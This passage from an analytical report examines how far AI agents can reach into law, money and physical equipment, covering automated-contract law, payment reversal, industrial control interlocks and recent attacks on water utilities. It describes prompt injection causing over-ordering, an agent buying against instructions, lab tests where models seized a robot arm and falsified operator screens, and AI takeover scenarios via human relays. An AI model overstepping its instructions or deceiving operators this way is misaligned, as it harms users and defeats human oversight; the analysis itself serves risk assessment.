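Hohfeld's definition needs two adjustments to fit the transacting grade. First, a program is not a legal person, so it cannot hold a power. The company holds the power and the program carries out the steps that exercise it, even if nobody at the company chose that particular purchase. Second, the definition is very broad, since someone who deliberately floods a street also changes legal relations by coming to owe compensation. The transacting grade excludes such harm and covers only acts that the law recognises as ways of changing legal relations, such as ordering, paying or cancelling.

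A legal change depends on other people recognising it, so they can sometimes undo it by a decision alone, which is impossible with a physical change such as draining a tank. If a court finds that the chlorine contract was never valid, the company never owed the money. A bank may refuse or return a payment, and a supplier may agree not to hold the company to an obvious mistake.

### The UN model law on automated contracting

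UNCITRAL, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, and the UN General Assembly recommended it to all states that December. It is a template for national legislation and binds nobody until a country enacts it. It covers any computer system that can act without a person's review, whether or not the system always gives the same output for the same input, so it applies to agents built on language models and to much simpler programs.

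Under article 5, a contract is not invalid solely because no person reviewed the steps that formed it. It can still be challenged on other grounds. In the guide that accompanies the law, UNCITRAL (2025) gives the example of two parties who have agreed that a human must take a certain step. The article also covers actions taken after a contract forms, so an insurer's automated refusal of a claim can have the same legal effect as a refusal from a member of staff.

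Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed how to attribute an automated system's actions, their agreement applies. Otherwise an action counts as that of the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result is surprising. To identify that person, a court might consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user need not have known about the particular action. If the water company rents its purchasing agent from a software firm, the orders would normally be the water company's own. The company might have a claim against the software firm, but the Model Law leaves such claims to other law.

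Attributing an order to the water company does not settle who finally bears the loss. The company could accept that the order was its own and still argue that ordinary contract law releases it from the contract because of a mistake.

Article 8 deals with that situation. UNCITRAL starts from the principle that whoever uses an automated system in trade bears the risk of its output. As an exception, Article 8 prevents the other party from relying on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Countries may leave the article out because some of those involved in drafting it thought that existing law dealt with unexpected actions and that a new rule might interfere with that law.

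Suppose the company has bought ten drums of chlorine a month for years, and its agent orders 10,000. The supplier would have trouble showing that it thought the order was intended. If the agent orders 40, the company may be just as surprised, but the supplier could reasonably assume that demand had risen, and the company would have to pay. The exception therefore offers little protection against plausible mistakes, which may be more common than absurd ones for an agent that writes fluently and gives reasons.

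According to the guide, article 8 also covers outputs affected by interference from third parties. A prompt injection that makes the agent order too much chlorine could qualify, but only if the supplier had reason to notice that something was wrong.

### Payment initiation and action initiation

The Model Law deals with contracts in general. Some countries also license the firms that act on a customer's behalf. The EU's second Payment Services Directive lets firms read a customer's bank data with consent, but treats "payment initiation" as a separate service with stricter conditions. A firm that only reads account information can register under a lighter regime, while one that starts payments needs full authorisation and at least €50,000 of capital. A payment initiation firm may never hold the customer's money or change the amount, the payee or any other feature of the payment.

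If a customer reports a payment they did not authorise, their bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day and then recover the money from the initiation firm if that firm was at fault. The customer therefore doesn't have to work out which company's software failed. But this protection covers only unauthorised payments. If a customer tells an agent to "find a good plumber and pay the deposit", the agent chooses both the payee and the amount, so it is hard to say what the customer authorised.

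Australia added "action initiation" to its Consumer Data Right in 2024, two years after ministers introduced the bill. The law allows an accredited firm to pass on a customer's instruction, such as a request to change energy supplier, and the business that receives it must not treat it worse than one the customer makes directly. A minister has to declare each type of action before firms can use the scheme for it. The law regulates only how the instruction is passed on, and existing rules cover the resulting payment or contract.

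Both schemes treat the ability to act as distinct from the ability to read. They also assume that a customer has decided what should happen and that the firm only conveys the decision. A software agent that itself makes part of the decision fits neither scheme neatly.

### Quoine v B2C2

The leading case on contracts between programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran an exchange on which people traded one cryptocurrency for another. Its program placed about 98 per cent of the market-making trades, the standing offers that let others buy and sell at any time, and took its prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program to match. The program could no longer fetch outside prices, and the exchange began to run short of offers.

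The trading firm B2C2 had prepared for an empty market. Its software needed a starting price for its calculations, so its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback of 10 bitcoin per ether, another cryptocurrency. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

On 19 April the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might not be able to repay it. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer, which was now B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, when the ether was worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate. The customers did not have that much bitcoin, so their balances went below zero. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed all 13 trades.

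B2C2 sued and won. Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible". Quoine cited a risk statement on its website warning that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the court held that nothing in the contract let Quoine cancel the trades on its own.

Quoine also argued that the trades were void for mistake. In Singapore, as in England, a contract can fail if one side was seriously mistaken about it and the other side knew. Neither program had knowledge in the relevant sense, so the court considered what the programmer of B2C2's software knew. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the test was whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the program's offer, and acted to take advantage of the mistake. The programmer's knowledge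 counts from the time of programming until the contract forms. The majority found no mistake that could undo the trades.

Jonathan Mance, the only one of the five judges to dissent, would have allowed the trades to be undone. He thought the court should ask how a reasonable trader would have reacted on learning of the prices, and that anyone would have seen a fundamental error. His approach protects people against freak trades. The majority's approach gives traders more certainty, because a firm can tell from what its programmer knew whether its contracts will be upheld.

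The majority's test is less suited to an agent built on a language model. B2C2's program was deterministic, so the same inputs always produced the same output, and it made sense to ask what Boonen expected it to do. Neither the developer of a language model nor the business that uses it can foresee every offer it might write. Counting knowledge gained up to the moment of the contract helps if someone is watching the agent, but many people use agents so that they don't have to watch. UNCITRAL considered a rule for determining a party's state of mind when software acts for it, but left the matter to judges.

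### Moffatt v Air Canada

An agent can also cost its owner money even if it cannot make transactions. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to the airline's policy, which did not allow claims after the journey. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, travelled and applied for the reduction, and the airline refused.

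British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ruled for Moffatt in February 2024. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

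The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on them. It did not find that the chatbot had made a contract or changed the fare policy. Air Canada therefore owed damages for the harm, as it would if an employee had carelessly given the same wrong answer, and the chatbot did not have the transacting grade of reach.

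The distinction mattered little to the airline, because the damages were based on the difference between the fare Moffatt paid and the reduced fare, roughly what a binding promise of the reduction would have cost. A business that checks only its agents' payment tools would overlook this kind of loss. A small-claims ruling does not bind other courts, but the reasoning is ordinary negligence law and would apply to much larger sums.

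### Reversing a payment

The harm an agent can do with £10,000 depends partly on whether its owner can get the money back. Card payments are among the easiest to reverse. The cardholder complains to their bank, which can reclaim the money from the shop's bank through a chargeback. The shop may contest this with evidence, such as proof of delivery, and the card network's rules determine the outcome.

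Chargebacks work best for familiar problems, such as a thief using the card or a shop failing to send the goods. An agent's mistake may fit neither case. The water company's agent might misread a request and buy the wrong grade of chlorine, but the company gave the agent the card and the supplier delivered what the agent ordered.

In the United States the type of card also matters, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out. Federal debit card rules protect consumers against unauthorised payments, but a payment generally does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave the card or login to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. The rules refer to a person, and it is unclear how they apply to a program. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights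 Loom* reports that financial lawyers expect transactions by AI agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

Large transfers between banks are much harder to undo. On Fedwire, the US Federal Reserve's system for large payments, a payment becomes final when the Fed credits the receiving bank, and the sending bank cannot then reverse it. This protects other banks, because otherwise one bank's failure could undo payments they had already relied on to make their own.

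A final payment can still leave the recipient with a duty to return the money. In 2020 Citibank meant to send about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but accidentally sent them nearly $900 million. Some returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, and a trial judge ruled that they could. An appeal court reversed the decision in 2022. Citibank needed two years in court to win, even though it could identify everyone it had paid.

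A cryptocurrency transfer on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, does not go through a bank that could reverse it. Once the network has accepted the transfer and added enough entries after it, usually only someone with the recipient's private key can send the money back. A court can order the recipient to return it, but the order is little help if nobody knows who the recipient is.

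Even this kind of finality depends on people accepting the ledger. In 2016 an attacker drained ether worth tens of millions of dollars from an investment fund called The DAO. Most Ethereum users adopted new software that moved the money to where investors could reclaim it. Others refused, and their version of the ledger survives as Ethereum Classic. Few victims of a mistaken payment could persuade a whole network to reverse it.

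In Quoine's case, by contrast, the trades were entries in the exchange's own accounts, so Quoine could easily reverse them, but it had no right to. An operator who gives an agent a wallet should know whether its payments can be reversed, both technically and legally.

### Knight Capital

A right to reverse mistakes is less useful when software makes mistakes faster than people can find them. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, then one of the largest firms trading US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

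The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the causes in an order the following year. Knight had put new trading code on seven of its servers but missed the eighth. On that server, a setting meant to switch on the new code instead switched on a disused function, which kept sending orders without registering that Knight had already filled them. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 a second.

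Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with the old function, but the emails were not designed as alarms and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and the old function started running on those too.

Exchanges can cancel trades at clearly wrong prices, but the New York Stock Exchange did so for only the six stocks whose prices had moved the most. Knight had to keep or sell the other shares it had bought. A rule like article 8 would have been little help. The trades were absurd only in total, which no single seller could see, and each seller received the market price at that moment, so none had reason to suspect a mistake.

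Knight's program followed fixed rules and was far simpler than today's agents. An agent built on a language model usually takes seconds over each step, so it could not place 1,500 orders a second by calling a tool for each one. But it could write and run a program that does. If several hundred copies of an agent each placed a sensible order for the same water company, the orders could also add up to an absurd total, though more slowly.

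A limit on the total might have saved Knight, but a limit on each order would not have, since the individual orders were unremarkable. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares built up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. For the water company, the equivalent would be a daily spending cap at the bank, which would apply however many orders the agent placed and whether or not anyone was watching.

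### Agent payment protocols

As more tools become able to take payments, companies are building ways to show what a user has authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses "mandates", digital records that the user signs cryptographically so that others can detect any later change. In the original design, users approve the final basket if they are present, or sign conditions beforehand, such as a maximum price, if they will be away.

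OpenAI was more cautious with ChatGPT Wallet, which it launched in November 2026. Its agents can pay merchants, but the user must approve every purchase. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, predicts that this safeguard will not last, because an agent that needs approval each time is only "a faster checkout button". Wagman founded an AI company and is not neutral, but the prediction is plausible, since convenience is the main reason to use such an agent. Approval also protects people only partly, judging by how many testers in Anthropic's study let a dangerous command through.

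Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes what can go wrong without a mandate. A user asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The shop records an order from the user's account, the payment service records a charge, and the AI company records the instruction not to buy. All three records are accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. The shop accepted the order because the agent held an access token, a digital pass that the user may have approved weeks earlier, and the instruction not to buy never left the AI company's system.

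The article proposes sending the restriction along with the order. The AI company would sign a record linking the user's account, the agent and the task, with limits that other companies' software can check before each action. The user would see and approve these limits before the agent started. A shop would then reject an order placed under a "no purchase" task, which would make the user's instruction closer to a limit on the agent's reach.

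Signed limits help less when the agent stays within them but chooses badly. In Wagman's example, a user gives an agent $5,000 to plan a family holiday. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and it accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The user authorised the spending, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. A signature can prove what the user approved, but not that the agent understood what the user wanted. More detailed mandates could catch some of these errors, for instance by requiring the agent to ask before booking anything non-refundable, but the user would have to think of each condition in advance.

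### Liability for an agent's mistaken purchases

As of late 2026, no general rule in the United States determines who pays for such mistakes. Wagman lists five candidates: the user whose instruction was unclear, the AI company whose model misinterpreted it, the merchant whose own agent got the better deal, the platform that ranked the options, and the payment company that processed the purchase.

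Banks have begun to address responsibility for the actions of customers' AI tools in their terms. Under Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), which took effect on 24 November, the bank may treat a request from a customer's outside AI tool as if it came directly from the customer, and may also block such tools. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reports that major US banks are making customers fully liable for incorrect transfers by AI assistants, which goes further than the wording of Wells Fargo's summary.

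These terms resemble the agreed attribution in article 7 of the Model Law, and they have similar limits. They apply between the bank and its customer, so they do not prevent the customer from suing the AI company. US law also bars banks from making consumers waive their statutory rights over electronic payments, so the terms matter most where those rights do not apply.

PYMNTS reports that a New York enforcement attorney told a banking conference that AI companies should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. The argument for this is that only the AI company can improve the model, and it will have more reason to do so if it pays for the mistakes. The argument for leaving the loss with users is that they choose the agent, write the instructions and can set a spending limit. AI companies might respond to full liability by charging everyone more or asking for approval so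 often that the agent becomes useless.

Wagman suggests placing the loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. When the card industry introduced chips, it similarly made shops and banks that had not adopted them bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave them a strong reason to upgrade. The principle is harder to apply to agents, because who could have prevented the loss most cheaply depends on the mistake. A user can easily set a budget, but only the AI company can stop its model from confusing two weekends. Any such rule would therefore need reliable records of what the user asked for and what the agent did.

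The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would require some of those records. According to Fortune, agents authorised to act for a user would generally have to log their actions in real time, and NIST would identify or develop standards for verifying that the user had delegated authority. The bill would not expressly require records that connect the user's instruction to the shop's order and the bank's payment, the connection missing in the shirt example.

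Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in October that major US banks had found outside agents operating in customers' accounts, usually with the customer's login and permission but against the bank's rules. Many banks could not tell whether the customer had directed the agent's actions. Morgan Stanley has begun to block outside agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them. Most banks allow read-only access or are moving towards it, which lets customers use agents to track their spending but not to make payments.

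## Direct control of physical equipment

An agent that controls physical equipment can start a pump without a person carrying out its command. If this makes a tank overflow, no court or bank can reverse the spill as they might a payment, and someone has to stop the pump and deal with the water.

### From a command to moving water

To start a pump, the water company's control-room agent calls a tool such as "start pump 2", and the scaffolding turns the call into a message to the supervisory system. Operators use this software, which engineers often call SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), to monitor the whole works and send commands to it. The supervisory system checks that the agent's login is allowed to start pumps, then passes the request to a programmable logic controller, a small, rugged computer near the pump.

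The controller runs a short program repeatedly, usually many times a second. On each pass it reads its sensors, works through its rules and sets its outputs. If the rules allow the pump to run, the controller switches on a weak electrical signal. The signal closes a heavy-duty switch, which connects the pump's motor to the mains. The motor is the actuator, the part that turns a signal into movement. It drives the pump, and the water in the tank begins to rise. A level sensor then reports the change to the controller, the supervisory system and the agent.

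The agent's reach depends on where it connects to this chain. If it can only send requests through the supervisory system, the controller still applies its rules to them. If it can also reprogram the controller, it can change those rules. The agent has the actuating grade in both cases, but in the second it can make the pump do things the controller's programmer meant to prevent.

### Interlocks, physical limits and manual override

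A command can fail at any point in the chain. The table gives an example for each point, using an agent that tries to overfill a tank.

| Point in the chain | What can stop the command | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory system | The agent's login does not cover this pump | The agent may obtain another login |
| Controller | A rule keeps the pump off when the tank is full | Someone may change the rule, or the level reading may be wrong |
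| Motor circuit | A float in the tank cuts the power at a fixed height | The float may stick |
| Pump house | A worker turns a switch from "remote" to "off" | A worker has to be there |
| Tank | An overflow pipe carries away the excess | Water may arrive faster than the pipe can carry it |

The float is an interlock, a safety mechanism that blocks a dangerous equipment state whatever command the equipment receives. The controller's rule is also an interlock, but only against people and programs that cannot edit it. The FBI and EPA alert *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) mentions at least one organisation that found altered controller programs after discrepancies at several sites. The agencies advise utilities to keep each controller's key switch in the position that blocks changes to its program. Software cannot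 turn the key, so an agent would need help from someone at the site to change a locked program.

An interlock protects only against the dangers its designer anticipated. The float prevents an overflow but does nothing if the agent stops the pump and lets the tank run dry. Many machines are safe when off, so designers make them switch off when something fails. A town's water supply has no such simple safe state, because pumping too much or too little can do harm.

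Physical limits often matter because they give people time to intervene. Suppose a tank holds 1,000 cubic metres and is 60 per cent full, and the pump adds 50 cubic metres an hour more than the town uses. The tank will take eight hours to overflow. An operator who checks the levels every four hours should notice and stop the pump by hand. But the operator could not react in time to a fault that wrecks a motor in ten seconds, so the company needs an automatic cut-out for that.

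Manual override also requires a person who knows how to run the equipment without the computer. The FBI and EPA tell utilities to practise manual operation and to test their backups and fail-safes. If a pumping station has run automatically for twenty years and its last experienced operator has retired, the hand-operated valve may still be there but offer little protection.

### Observability and controllability

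An agent with one sensor can sometimes work out more than the sensor measures. An agent with one pump may control several tanks or only one. The engineer Rudolf Kalman defined both ideas exactly in his 1960 paper *On the General Theory of Control Systems*.

Kalman's definitions concern a system's state, the numbers that describe it at one moment, such as the water levels in its tanks. The outputs are the sensor readings, and the inputs are the actuators' actions.

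- A system is observable if its outputs and inputs over some finite time are enough to work out its state at the start of that time.
- A system is controllable if, from any starting state, some choice of inputs can bring it to zero in a finite time. For simple systems like the one below, this is equivalent to being able to take it from any state to any other.

Suppose tank 1 drains into tank 2, and tank 2 drains into the town's pipes. Let x₁ and x₂ be the two water levels in metres, and let a pump add water to tank 2 at a rate of u metres a minute. If x₁′ and x₂′ are the rates at which the levels change, then:

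x₁′ = −0.1x₁

x₂′ = 0.1x₁ − 0.2x₂ + u

Tank 1 loses water at a rate of a tenth of its level per minute, and all of it flows into tank 2. Tank 2 loses water at a fifth of its own level per minute.

Suppose the only sensor is in tank 2. It measures x₂, and a series of readings shows how fast x₂ is changing. If the agent also knows what the pump is doing, x₁ is the only unknown in the second equation, so the agent can calculate the level in tank 1 without a sensor there: x₁ = 10(x₂′ + 0.2x₂ − u). For example, if the level in tank 2 is 1 metre and rising by 0.1 metres a minute with the pump off, the level in tank 1 must be 3 metres.

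Engineers test larger systems with the observability matrix, a grid of numbers. Its first row describes how the sensor's reading depends on the two levels. This row is (0, 1) because the sensor responds only to x₂. The second row describes how the reading's rate of change depends on the levels, which is (0.1, −0.2) from the second equation. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent rows. Neither row here is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2. The system is observable because the rank equals the number of levels.

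The pump in tank 2 is much less useful to the agent than the sensor. The first equation does not contain u, so the pump cannot affect tank 1, whose level halves about every seven minutes regardless. The same result follows from the controllability matrix. Its first column is the pump's direct effect on the two levels, (0, 1), and its second is the effect that follows as water flows through the system, (0, −0.2). The second column is a multiple of the first, so the rank is only 1 and the system is not controllable.

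If the company moves the pump to tank 1, the columns become (1, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1). The rank is then 2, and the agent can control both levels, because water it adds to tank 1 later reaches tank 2. But if the company moves the sensor to tank 1, the sensor would give no information about tank 2, because water does not flow back up from the lower tank.

| Sensor | Pump | Levels the agent can work out | Levels the agent can control |
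|---|---|---|---|
| Tank 2 | Tank 2 | Both | Tank 2 only |
| Tank 2 | Tank 1 | Both | Both |
| Tank 1 | Tank 2 | Tank 1 only | Tank 2 only |
| Tank 1 | Tank 1 | Tank 1 only | Both |

The agent has one sensor and one pump in all four cases, so an inventory of its connections would be the same for each. The third case is the most awkward because the agent would be filling a tank without being able to work out how full it is.

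Kalman's test does not account for the limits of real equipment. It allows u to take any value, including negative values, which would mean pumping water out. A real pump on tank 1 may only be able to add water. If the level in tank 2 starts below the level in tank 1, such a pump can never raise it above the level in tank 1, even though the rank is 2. This is because when the levels are equal, both fall at the same rate without pumping, and any pumping raises tank 1 first. The pump's capacity also matters. Keeping tank 1 at 3 metres takes 0.3 metres of water a minute, so a pump that delivers 0.2 cannot do it.

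The test also leaves out cost, and it shows only whether the agent can reach a state, not whether it can stay there. With steady pumping into tank 1, the upper tank always settles at twice the level of the lower one, so the agent could bring both tanks to 2 metres for a moment but could not hold them there. The results are also only as accurate as the equations. If dirt half blocked the pipe between the tanks, the agent would infer the wrong level for tank 1 from the sensor in tank 2.

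### Approved advice, thermostats and false readings

Some arrangements are harder to grade than a pump that responds to a command. Suppose an agent recommends a pumping schedule each morning and an engineer approves it. The agent has the actuating grade if approval sends the schedule straight to the controller, but not if the engineer has to type in the settings, even if the engineer copies every figure without thinking.

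An engineer who copies everything is a poor safeguard, so the second agent may have almost as much influence as the first. It is still slower, because it cannot change the settings every second or act while the engineer is asleep. It also cannot affect the equipment if the engineer stops copying.

Suppose an agent can set an office thermostat that accepts only temperatures from 16 to 24 degrees. The agent has the actuating grade because the boiler fires without anyone's help. An assessor should also record the range, because it limits what the agent can do with that grade. The thermostat enforces the range whether or not the agent obeys its instructions, but the agent could still waste fuel by switching the setting between 16 and 24 all night.

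False readings are the hardest case to classify. Suppose an agent can alter the operator's screen but cannot send commands to any equipment. If it shows a full tank as nearly empty and the operator starts the pump, the tank overflows, but the agent has made only a non-binding write because a person carried out the act. If the agent instead alters the reading that the controller uses, the controller itself starts the pump. That is actuation, like the edit to the target level in the settings file.

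False readings are especially dangerous when combined with control of the equipment, because an operator who sees normal readings has no reason to use the manual override.

### Google's data-centre cooling

Google moved from advice to direct control in its own data centres. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind developed a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment. It used neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, to predict from past sensor data how much energy different settings would need. DeepMind reported that the system cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 per cent. Operators reviewed the recommendations and applied them, so the system did not have the actuating grade.

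The operators found that this took too much effort. In 2018 DeepMind announced that the system now controlled the cooling directly at several data centres. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the results of many combinations of actions, and chose the one that would use the least energy within its safety constraints. It then sent instructions to the data centre, where the local control system checked them against its own constraints before carrying them out. The savings grew from about 12 per cent to about 30 per cent over nine months. The figures for direct control and for advice come from different trials, so they do not show that direct control saved less.

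DeepMind kept the system within a narrower operating range than the equipment could handle, giving up some possible savings for safety. The system discarded actions whose results it predicted with low confidence. Operators could also switch from AI control to the ordinary automatic rules at any time.

The task and the kind of equipment were the same in both years. The grade changed because the software could now adjust the cooling without waiting for a person, a step Google took for convenience. Wagman expects that convenience will also lead people to stop approving each purchase a shopping agent makes. Google could make the change fairly safely because the local control system remained in place and could reject a bad instruction. A company that removed the operator without such a system would take a much larger risk.

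### The Norwegian dam

On 7 April 2025 hackers took control of a dam at Bremanger in western Norway. They released about 500 litres of water a second for four hours, according to Reuters' *Norway spy chief blames Russian hackers for dam sabotage in April* (2025). That comes to about 7,200 cubic metres, or nearly three Olympic swimming pools.

The water did little harm. Water Power Magazine reported that there were no injuries or damage, that the water was well below flood capacity, and that the dam mainly serves fish farming. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Breach Norwegian Dam, Open Water Valves for 4 Hours* (2025) adds that the valves were fully open and that the river could carry the extra flow. The hackers therefore had full control of the valves, and the width of the valves and the size of the river limited the result. The same command might have been dangerous if the river had already been in flood.

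Norway blamed Russia that August. Beate Gangås, the head of its security service, said that such operations aim to cause fear and unrest. Euromaidan Press' *Norway’s domestic intelligence suspects Russian trace in cyber sabotage of dam* quotes her as saying that those behind them "don't necessarily aim to cause damage". If she is right, the small amount of damage is weak evidence of how much an intruder who wanted to do more could have caused, at this dam or at one above a town.

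### The 2026 attacks on US water utilities

The Hacker News (2026) reported that hackers attacked the control equipment of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July 2026. State officials kept most details confidential, and WNOV (2026), a Milwaukee radio station, could name only four of the places.

The most serious known case was in Braham, a city of about 1,700 people. The mayor told MPR News that the attackers got into the well's control system and turned the well off. The city asked residents to use less water, and staff restarted the system within an hour and a half. Until then, the town drew on the water stored in its tower, which saved the supply, according to Stengle and Tucker (2026) in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant*. An operator had noticed the problem, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks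 in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems*, and the city has since disconnected the plant from the internet.

Other towns lost some automatic control or remote monitoring but kept the water running. DysruptionHub's *Alpena Township, Michigan, restores water and sewer monitoring after cyberattack* (2026) describes one such case.

| Place | What the attack disrupted | What happened to the service |
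|---|---|---|
| Braham | The well | The tower supplied the town until staff restarted the well |
| Plymouth | Communications with two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations | Crews ran the system by hand |
| South St. Paul | Automatic controls for drinking water | Staff ran the system by hand |
| Maple Plain | Some automatic controls | Normal service continued, though the city declared a local emergency |
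| Alpena Township | Remote monitoring | Water and sewer services continued |

Utilities in at least seven states reported incidents to the FBI, and the effects included flooding and loss of pressure. Low pressure is a health risk because it may let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. The FBI and EPA found that the harm depended partly on whether a utility used the controller to monitor equipment or to control it, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation.

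The first of those factors is close to the distinction between reading information and controlling equipment. Alpena Township could no longer monitor its system, but the water kept flowing. Similarly, an attack on Polish energy sites in December 2025 cut communications with wind and solar farms, which kept generating power. Braham's attackers, by contrast, could stop the well. A utility can safely wait longer when it has only lost monitoring, because it can send someone to check the tank levels, whereas a town without a working well has only the water in its tower.

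Official accounts of the scale are not easy to reconcile. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 100 targeted systems in at least 12 states in July, but no significant disruption. The FBI, however, reported flooding. The two agencies could both be right if CISA does not count a brief local flood as significant. Most of the targets may also have suffered no physical effect, so the number of targets is a poor measure of the damage.

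*AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) likewise describes the disruption as limited. Water pressure changed in some towns, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. Around the same time, an attack led a British power plant to shut down for four days without affecting the country's wider supply. *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States* (Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI) notes that officials had no evidence of unsafe drinking water.

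AI had some part in these attacks. Sabin reports that US officials warned in August that hackers were using an AI-generated program against a device common in water systems. Experts told Sabin that AI mainly reduces the time and specialist knowledge an attacker needs. This doesn't mean that an AI agent chose to turn off Braham's well. The well would have stopped for any sender whose command the controller accepted.

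### Booz Allen's laboratory tests

In October 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen published tests in which AI agents moved physical equipment. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an isolated laboratory in Virginia that stood in for a factory, with hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robot arm. The models received the boundaries of the network but no engineering documents, and they met all eight of Booz Allen's objectives. In the last test, a model found the robot arm, took control of it and moved it.

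In one run, a model went from the edge of the network to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. That would be too fast for an operator who checks the tanks every four hours. In another test, a model found that one supervisory gateway gave it access to fourteen devices, including every programmable controller it had identified. It also found that it could send them real commands and "make the operator screens lie" at the same time. An operator relying on those screens might not know there was anything to override.

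The safeguards had mixed results. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and in one run a setting on the equipment blocked a remote attempt to start a motor. But Pogorelec writes that the models often changed their method or found another route. A single interlock may therefore delay a capable agent without protecting everything else the agent can reach.

Booz Allen required the models to pause for a person's approval before any physical action. The tests still count as actuation because the person only approved the movement, and the models carried it out. The tests also show how an agent can gain a grade of reach that nobody gave it. The models started with a network connection and no control over the arm, so a list of their initial tools would have missed their most important capability.

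A laboratory has no night shift that might notice something odd and shut the equipment down, and a model can meet every objective without succeeding on every attempt. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the subject, having launched an AI product for detecting cyber threats in July (Edwards, 2026, *Booz Allen Adds Vellox Ranger to AI Cyber Defense Suite*). These points don't cast doubt on the basic result that a model found and moved a real machine.

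Tests of planning alone are weaker evidence of physical control. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports on a study by the security company Frenos, which gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them for complete attack plans. Three models succeeded in about 90 per cent of attempts, while three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in 17.9 to 31.9 per cent. No equipment moved in these tests, so a key switch or a float might still have stopped a plan that was counted as successful.

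In May 2026 the industrial security company Dragos reported that an attacker had used commercial AI, mostly Claude, in an intrusion into several Mexican government organisations. According to Pogorelec, the AI identified a water-sector management interface as a possible route to the equipment controls, but Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached them.

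## How information and money produce physical effects through people

An agent that controls no equipment can still change the physical world if it can get a person to do the work. Suppose the water company's customer-desk agent can only read records and send email. It confuses Mill Lane with Mill Road and emails a contractor to ask for the wrong street's water to be shut off. The contractor closes the valve, and forty houses lose their water even though the agent's email was only a non-binding write.

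A human relay is a person or organisation that turns an agent's words or payments into physical acts. Examples include a contractor and a chlorine supplier whose staff load a lorry. Ordinary business depends on relays, and most of them do harmless work. Writers on AI risk disagree about how large an effect an agent could produce through them.

### The argument for large effects without a body

*Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives a well-known hypothetical example. An AI with only an internet connection learns to design proteins and emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order. It then finds someone who can be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled by the right background story" into mixing the vials that arrive. The proteins form tiny machines that the AI can direct, perhaps a week after it learned to design proteins.

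The tiny machines are still speculative. Programs such as AlphaFold can now predict the shapes of many proteins, but nobody has designed proteins that work like this.

Holden Karnofsky makes the argument without assuming exotic technology or superhuman intelligence in his 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. The AIs he describes can do only what a skilled person could do working remotely from a computer. They make money through research and trading, recruit human allies, and get those allies to rent property and servers. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who attack civilisation using only the internet. He considers whether such AIs could win if they tried, leaving aside whether they would try.

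After a website began letting software hire people, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) suggested in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* that people who assess threats should ask, "What can AI agents pay a human to do?"

All three versions need roughly the same four premises:

1. People will do many kinds of physical work for a customer they never meet.
2. An agent can get the money or trust it needs to order that work.
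3. The people involved will not notice anything wrong, or will not refuse.
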